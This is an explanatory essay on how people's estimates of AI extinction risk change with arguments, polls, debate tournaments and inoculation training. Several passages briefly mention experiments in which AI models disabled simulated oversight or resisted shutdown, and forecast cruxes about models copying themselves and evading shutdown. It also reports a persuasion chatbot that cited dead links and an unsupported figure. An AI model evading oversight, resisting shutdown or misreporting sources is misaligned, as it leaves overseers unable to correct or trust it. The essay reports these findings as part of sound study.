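Fantl replies that unread evidence doesn't always matter. People who have read none of the extensive literature denying the Holocaust still know that the Holocaust happened, because the evidence they do have is so strong. Ballantyne allows for such exceptions, and also for cases where we know that the source is unreliable, such as smoking research funded by a cigarette company. The two disagree mainly about how common the exceptions are. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, adds a distinction he finds in Harman, whose examples are often cited on this question. On Harman's view, evidence that a person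 has not seen can stop her from knowing something without making it unreasonable for her to believe it.

The problem looks less severe for someone who holds a probability instead of a firm belief. Suppose she gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and has a large pile of unread papers. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that reading them would raise her estimate to 32%, and a nine-in-ten chance that it would lower it to 2%. The weighted average of these is 5%. It must match her current estimate if her probabilities are consistent, because if she expected the papers to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. The unread papers give her good reason to admit that her estimate could change a lot, but not to change it now.

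The exception is when she knows her reading has been one-sided. If everything she has read came from people who think the danger is exaggerated, she can expect the papers she hasn't read to contain better arguments for the danger than she has seen, so she should raise her estimate before reading them. A reader who has spent a year among people who expect disaster should lower hers for the same reason.

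## What happens to people's beliefs when they are shown AI risk arguments?

Most people who read or hear an argument that AI could cause human extinction don't change their estimate of the risk. Among those who do, more raise it than lower it, unless the argument comes with objections. Many of the studies are small or lack a control group, and none can show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

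### The AI Impacts polls

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 people. Each person first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Some people instead read a control argument. The same introduction presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

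In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If the arguments were equally likely to raise or lower estimates, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the mean estimate of 24% and the median of 11%.

Including counterarguments seems to have reversed the effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. When it cut the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. The first poll was tiny, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so some other difference between the polls may explain the results. But the reversal fits the experiment with one-sided arguments about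 merging a school.

Some of the changes were probably accidental. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or choosing a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they could not find the same spot again. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading any arguments, possibly because the buttons included "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%", which made low answers look normal. The format of the question may have affected people's answers more than the arguments did.

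### Compelling arguments about music

The control argument, that AI will contribute to music production, ranked third out of eleven for being compelling but third from the bottom for raising estimates of extinction risk. People may have been rating whether they agreed with what they had read, and they could easily agree with this claim without becoming more worried about extinction. Other answers are harder to explain, such as that of one participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

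So when people say an argument is compelling, that is a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds, which is a problem for other research that relies on such reports. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute introduction to catastrophic risks from AI, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 21% said they were much more concerned. In AI Impacts' largest poll, only 20% raised their estimates. The materials and participants were different, but part of the gap probably comes from asking people how their views changed instead of measuring the change.

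The same caution applies to a finding that seems to point the other way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They may be right, but a message can be less compelling than one about children and still raise people's estimates of the risk.

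AI Impacts also ranked the arguments by how much they changed people's estimates, which is a better measure. The ranking is weak evidence that laypeople respond to the quality of AI risk arguments. Arguments that the people running the polls considered weak, such as one about AI systems being powerful "black boxes" and one about AI simply having large impacts, ranked near the bottom. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. The argument about competent AI agents with the wrong goals, which is closest to Carlsmith's, ranked in the middle.

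This is only weak evidence, because each argument had about 45 readers if AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly. Around nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so the order of the list could have changed if a few people had answered differently. It was also only the pollsters' opinion that the arguments near the bottom were weak.

### Why expert opinion lowered estimates

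The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who worry about AI often use it in public. A commenter on the results suggested that this was because the argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, and most participants had started with a higher figure. Learning that specialists say 5% gives someone who thinks the risk is 24% a good reason to lower her estimate, and someone who thinks it is 1% a good reason to raise hers. If so, participants were responding sensibly, even though the argument was meant to make them more worried.

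Alternatively, people may distrust the experts. When AI Impacts posted its list on LessWrong, readers also found expert opinion the least compelling argument. One of them said that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of human-level AI, and that slight changes to the question shifted their forecasts of when it would arrive by 20 years. But distrust would better explain people ignoring the experts than moving towards their figure. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to read about either the 5% figure or a respected expert who gives a much higher one.

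### An hour at Harvard

People spent only a few minutes on the AI Impacts polls. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who had spent about an hour on the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

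About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the median answer moved up by only one range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

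The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. This table does not include one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

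Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is little evidence that the event lowered experts' estimates, but better evidence that it raised them less often than other people's. If each expert had been as likely to raise their estimate as the rest of the audience, there would have been about a 1% chance that none of them did. Starting estimates did not differ much with familiarity, so the experts had about as much room to go up as anyone else.

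One explanation is that the experts could see weaknesses that newcomers missed. Another is that the experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account, while newcomers were reacting reasonably to new information. The survey can't distinguish between these. The event may also have affected how people described their earlier familiarity, since Kestin and Soares asked about it only afterwards. A person who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide that she had known very little before.

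Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little beforehand. Some of this increase may be justified, but an hour is not long for such a difficult subject, and people often feel they understand something before they do.

The study has serious weaknesses. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or higher, whereas the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject, and the speaker helped write the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

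They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favoring the hypothesis that people were more likely to raise their estimates than lower them over the hypothesis that both were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the audience's estimates rose during the evening, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### What a comparison group adds

An earlier set of tests also lacked a control group. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The increase was 4.8 points larger for videos than for articles, and 3 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for people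 with other levels of education. The education result is not very reassuring for educated laypeople, though it could mean that they understood the material better.

Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted an item as effective for anyone who then ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants did so. But she counted people who ranked AI lower as unchanged. By a similar rule, AI Impacts' largest poll would have been effective for 20% of people, even though another 15% changed in the opposite direction. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, because an average includes changes in both directions.

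Commenters on the study suggested reasons for one CNN video's success that don't depend on the quality of its arguments. One credited the fame of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, show how much results can depend on the comparison group. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and research by Anthropic on models that act against their users. Other people read neutral packets, some of which were about language models. The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales.

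| Opinion | "Doomsday" packet | Neutral packets on language models |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.41 to −0.29 |

The frightening "Doomsday" packet may well have made people more worried about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been, even though the first column shows no increase. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read that packet. The researchers had used different statements before and after. The early ones were mild, for example that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the harder-to-accept claim that humans might be unable to turn off advanced systems.

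The experiment mainly tested whether people react differently to descriptions of AI in human terms, such as "how they think" instead of "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most answers. This is mildly good news for lay readers, because they seem to have responded more to what the texts said than to this feature of their style.

The largest experiments used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on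 a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines randomly, which is good evidence that the headlines caused the change. It is less clear which belief changed, because their question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a catastrophe. The result also makes studies that use full arguments harder to interpret. Headlines give hardly any reasons, so if they can raise concern, a rise in concern after reading a full argument may have little to do with its reasoning.

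Specialists may react less strongly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read a randomly chosen text, such as a warning by computer scientist Stuart Russell or a comparison article from *WIRED*. Those who read warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the texts had any effect.

### Opposite articles, opposite beliefs

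In May 2024, a team funded by Georgia State University tested how Americans respond to articles on a broader question, whether AI will be good or bad for people. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another read an equally long article on its dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Compared with the control group, people who read the favourable article were more positive about AI's future effects by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and those who read the unfavourable one were more negative by 0.80 points. The unfavourable article also increased support for regulation and reduced trust in science to solve problems.

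These effects are clearer than the effect of reading a single sentence. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), 59% of people supported developing AI after reading one sentence about its promise, compared with 55% of those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity" and 58% of those who read neither.

The experiment comparing the two articles has a flaw. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to rush through, so it probably kept more careless participants. The articles were also mostly about everyday harms and benefits, not extinction. Still, the researchers assigned the articles at random, and the two articles moved people's beliefs in opposite directions. Unlike a one-sided study, the experiment therefore shows that at least one group moved away from the right answer, whatever AI's true effects turn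 out to be.

### A chatbot that argues for the danger

Researchers have tested persuasion by AI more thoroughly on conspiracy theories and public policy than on extinction risk. In 2025 Mikhail Samin and others released a chatbot designed to persuade people that AI could kill everyone. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes the chatbot. Users could rate from 0 to 10 how much it had changed their minds. The median of 24 ratings was 5, and the average was 4.46.

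These ratings show very little. Samin acknowledged that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. At least one person gave a zero because they already agreed, and some AI safety researchers gave high ratings although they were presumably already convinced. There was no control group, and the ratings are self-reports of persuasion, which misled AI Impacts' pollsters about music.

One critic found that the chatbot gave dead links and a figure of 69% that did not appear in the paper it cited. Samin replied that the chatbot rarely discussed surveys, usually gave valid arguments, and had told the same critic that most researchers do not think extinction is more likely than not. Another commenter asked whether the method would work just as well for false beliefs, such as the supposed dangers of vaccines. Samin answered that the method depended on being right, but added that he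 kept the chatbot's instructions private partly because someone might alter them to argue for anything. The conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest his worry was justified.

### Why nobody knows whether beliefs became more accurate

We would need to know the real risk to say whether a change of mind was an improvement. The Harvard audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is closer to the right answer if that is 90% but further from it if it is 5%. Nor can we tell whether the people who lowered their estimates after reading counterarguments became more accurate. Waiting to see what happens will not help much, because humanity could survive whether the risk had been 0.1% or 10%.

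Researchers could instead measure accuracy by whether people move closer to the specialists. By that standard, the Harvard audience and Georgiadis's participants became less accurate, and people who read AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion probably became more accurate. But this assumes that the median specialist is right, which is part of what the arguments are about. Kestin and Soares also asked a different question from the 2023 survey of researchers. They told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and a person could reasonably give a higher number under that assumption.

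### A test of sensitivity to argument quality

Even without knowing how large the risk from AI is, researchers could still test whether laypeople respond to the quality of arguments about it. They would need good and bad arguments on both sides. To choose the bad ones, they could ask specialists who disagree about the risk to find flaws they all recognize. For example, both an optimist and a pessimist should reject the claim that future AI systems will be safe because no AI system has destroyed humanity so far. Both should also reject the claim that a five-step disaster is 70% likely because each step has a 70% chance. A skilled writer could make all the arguments equally easy to read, so that laypeople didn't reject the bad ones for their writing.

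The researchers would then randomly give each person either one argument or an irrelevant one, like the argument about music, and measure the change in their estimate. The table gives invented results, in percentage points, for two groups of readers.

| Argument | Readers who ignore quality | Readers who notice quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good, for high risk | +6 | +6 |
| Bad, for high risk | +6 | +1 |
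| Good, for low risk | −5 | −5 |
| Bad, for low risk | −5 | −1 |

Both groups would look the same in a study like the one at Harvard, which tested only one side's case and had no deliberately flawed version for comparison. A study also needs arguments for low risk, because without them someone who dislikes every alarming argument could seem good at rejecting bad ones.

Such an experiment would need many more people than AI Impacts had. Suppose that individual changes in estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is only a guess. Researchers would then need about 2,100 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.3 points between two arguments. For a difference of 5 points, like the one in the table, they would need about 140 per argument.

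A second experiment could measure accuracy directly by asking people questions about AI that will soon have answers. Liu and colleagues included some forecasting questions in their quiz, and researchers could similarly ask how long a task the next models will complete on METR's tests, or whether a model resisted shutdown in an experiment with unpublished results. They could then check whether reading the arguments brought people's probabilities closer to what happened. Someone might do well on these questions and still misjudge whether humanity could lose power permanently, but doing badly would be a good reason to distrust their own judgement of the larger argument.

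Participants should also have time to look up unfamiliar terms, question people on both sides and return to the arguments later. Even the Harvard audience had only about an hour, far less time than forecasters and specialists have spent debating AI risk with each other.

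## Do long study and debate bring people to agree about AI risk?

Long study and debate have done little to make people agree about AI risk. In the two best tests, most participants ended with views close to the ones they started with, even though they had far more time than the Harvard audience and, in the second test, could explain most of the other side's case.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

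In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions settled within a few years. They debated in teams from June to October. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

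*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

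The two groups disagreed less about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected. Such results can't show whom to believe about extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

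Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, knowing they would not face embarrassment for decades if they were wrong. In support, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from systems nobody has built yet would make them too. Overestimating other people's worry is stronger evidence, because it suggests that these participants had mostly been talking to people who agreed with them.

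The tournament may also have been a poor test of debate. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and thought replies often took more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. AI was only one of many topics, and Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely come across the arguments about extinction.

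The exact percentages may also be unreliable. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower if asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the format would affect specialists and superforecasters much less, but nobody had checked.

### Eight weeks of closer debate

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a second study to try to fix these problems. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" specialists whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

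The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant and an opponent summarised each other's views on a video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

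The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had even less effect than these small changes suggest. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that governments and the public began paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Almost as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them, and the sceptics' average fell slightly. At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

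Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the concerned group correctly reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and the evidence was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported worries about fast progress, competition between companies and the difficulty of making AI systems safe. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. This is the most direct reply to the sceptics' favourite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics may have understood the case in general without absorbing the part that most challenged their view.

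Projects in which opposing researchers work together often end without anyone clearly changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the participants surveyed described a shift in someone's beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so a layperson who hasn't made up her mind might shift her view much more, as the newcomers at Harvard did. But 80 hours is two working weeks, more than most laypeople will ever spend on AI risk. If people can study a question that long and still end up where they began, someone's assurance that she has studied it carefully is weak evidence that she is right.

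### Looking for cruxes

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change what someone believes about a larger question. In this study the larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and nearly all the cruxes were about what would happen by 2030.

The best cruxes are questions whose answers would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. But Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. They will nearly agree about the risk once they know whether the explosion happened.

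Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and none worked nearly that well. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows how the answer would affect the views of a fairly typical pair of participants.

| Answer | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap (points) |
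|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them to 30.3 percentage points, while a "no" would reassure the concerned participant and narrow it to 19.2. The gap shrinks on average only because both think "no" is more likely. The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. With a compromise figure of 22%, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5% less than before.

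This result is disappointing, but no question could have been expected to move the sceptics far. If a person's estimate is consistent, it equals the average of the estimates she might later hold, so someone who says 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day say 1% or more. The study also asked about one event at a time, and several surprising events together might move them further.

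### Have events settled any of the cruxes?

The next table gives each group's median estimate of the risk if various events happen by 2030. When no such event was assumed, the median was about 0.1% for the sceptics and about 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities above | 1.0% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.0% | 28% |
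| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% |

By December 2026, events had not clearly settled any of these questions. Most could only have been answered "yes" by then, because a final "no" isn't possible until 2030. The experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight are relevant to the METR question, but a "yes" to that question requires all three abilities outside a simulation.

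Those experiments may count towards another question on the list, which asks whether there will be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains pursuing sub-goals such as self-preservation. One participant complained that the answer depended almost entirely on who was judging. This ambiguity hardly matters, because the median person in each group expected a "yes" to leave their estimate unchanged. A question about shutdown is also hard to judge. It asks whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive system of their own after it seeks power, for example by hacking, and a judge would have to decide whether a temporary pause counted.

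The concerned group would have lowered its risk estimate to 10% if corporate investment in AI had fallen to a quarter of its 2021 level. Investment has boomed instead, and such a fall now looks unlikely.

There was little reason to expect rapid progress in AI to persuade the sceptics either. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not AI met the study's standard for coding. They already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. A layperson who hears that a new model has beaten a benchmark therefore probably learns little about what divides the two groups.

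### Where the two groups agree

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one such outcome, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mainly over when such an outcome would happen.

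| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly to the totals.) The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant gave 2045. Three sceptics answered "never".

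The debate didn't produce agreement, but it showed where the groups disagreed. They mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how quickly it would gain power over the physical world, how often it would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tended to see change as gradual and the world as resilient. A layperson with limited time could skip the arguments about whether machines will ever be clever enough and concentrate on these questions.

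### Distrust of arguments with many steps

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future. One sceptic said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet. Another had grown suspicious of thought experiments after discussing many at college. They said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would persuade them more.

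The sceptics' response was close to epistemic learned helplessness. They could state most of the argument and offered few specific refutations, but kept their original view.

The superforecasters may have been right not to be persuaded. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. He added that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people working on AI safety have a motive to believe in the risk, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

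But the sceptics' verdict is weak evidence against the argument if they would have rejected a sound one too. If they would reject 95% of unsound arguments of this kind and 80% of sound ones, their verdict should lower someone's estimate that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 46%. The sceptics' forecasting records also come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

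The less flattering reading is that the sceptics failed to update. Distrusting an argument is a reason to stay at one's prior, but it doesn't explain why the prior should be as low as 0.1%. The sceptics gave reasons for the low figure, such as how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill people in remote places. But the concerned group preferred a different precedent, the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and choosing between precedents takes theoretical reasoning too. The sceptics also made a multi-step argument when they multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong.

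Waiting for demonstrations is also risky, since a convincing one might come too late to act on. And even if METR found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold but only to 1%, still far below the concerned group's.

Another commenter pointed out that it might be special pleading if the concerned group trusted long arguments only about AI. A third replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past experience counts against the prediction. Nobody has tested whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects, though the institute would like to.

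A layperson who shares the sceptics' distrust can usefully follow their example by writing down in advance what would change her mind and by how much. If no realistic event would move her estimate of the risk by more than a fraction of a percentage point, she isn't waiting for evidence.

### Are unconcerned specialists just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that some are unworried because they don't know the arguments. One of the AI safety concepts he asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

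Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The contrast looks more striking for another idea, scalable oversight, which refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about a quarter of the sample knew it that well, so the 15% is probably about four people.

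Field thinks the pattern may arise because experts become more worried once they understand the arguments. This is plausible, since many of them may know the case only from films. The readings that changed experts' views so little took less than five minutes, so they are a weak test of what a real education in the subject would do. The explanation fits less well with the sceptics in the institute's study, who learned the arguments over 80 hours and stayed sceptical, although the organisers had picked them partly for their low estimates.

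Self-selection could produce the same correlation. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, just as the people who know the most about astrology mostly believe in it. They may also be more likely to answer a survey on the subject, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed did so. Roughly 9% of his respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. Assuming, as a guess, that they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the other respondents, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. Familiarity would then explain little of the variation in views among the other 91%.

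Social influence is another possibility. Someone who joins a group of AI safety researchers picks up its opinions along with its vocabulary, and may find it awkward to keep one without the other. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 study, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that such people would do so because they had seen good new evidence, but they couldn't rule out a wish to conform.

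Field also found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A critic could use this to argue that experts worry because they don't know how AI works. The evidence for that is about as good as the evidence that other experts are calm because they don't know the case for danger.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could hold a lottery for places on a long AI safety course among specialists who had applied, then compare the winners' and losers' views on AI risk a year later. Self-selection couldn't explain a difference, because both groups had wanted to take the course. If half the winners studied alone and half in a class with colleagues worried about AI risk, the researchers could also see how much of any change came from those colleagues' influence.

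## Can people be trained to resist bad arguments without rejecting good ones?

Training can help people resist the particular claims and tricks it covers. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes people better at telling good information from bad, or just more suspicious of everything. Most of the evidence comes from studies that use news headlines and social media posts, which are much shorter and simpler than arguments about AI risk.

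### McGuire's experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. He likened people who have never heard a belief challenged, and so are confident in it but have no practice at defending it, to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He thought a weak attack would prompt them to build up defences, as a vaccine does. This kind of inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened version of the argument and explains what is wrong with it. Researchers also call it prebunking when it targets misinformation.

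*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students, using health beliefs that nearly all of them accepted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Students read short essays defending a belief, then an essay attacking it with two objections. The table shows how strongly they believed it afterwards on a 15-point scale.

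| What students read before the attack | Belief |
|---|---|
| (No defence and no attack) | 12.44 |
| Nothing | 9.94 |
| Arguments for the belief | 10.54 |
| Refutations of the objections used in the attack | 12.16 |
| Refutations of two other objections | 9.96 |
| Refutations of two other objections, and arguments for the belief | 11.25 |

Refuting an objection in advance protected students almost completely against that objection, but not against new ones. Earlier experiments had found some protection against new objections too, though less. Students who read only favourable arguments had the highest confidence if no attack followed (13.48), but this reading did little to help them withstand an attack.

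In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, who read the attack two to seven days after the defence. Inoculation again worked better than giving students favourable arguments or no preparation.

Inoculation can protect a mistaken belief against a good argument. McGuire chose the beliefs in his experiments because students accepted them, which doesn't make them true. One was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. The objections he refuted included the reasonable worry that yearly check-ups for everyone would overwhelm medical facilities.

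### Training against techniques

Refuting a claim in advance helps only if the trainer knows which claim people will hear. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues have instead tried to teach people the techniques that many misleading messages share. In their browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes spreading fake news and learn six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation.

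The group also made 90-second videos about five techniques, including the false dichotomy, as in "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues showed Americans either one of these videos or one about freezer burn. Participants then rated invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. Across the first five experiments, with 5,416 people, the videos improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but improved the ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by only 0.10 to 0.32.

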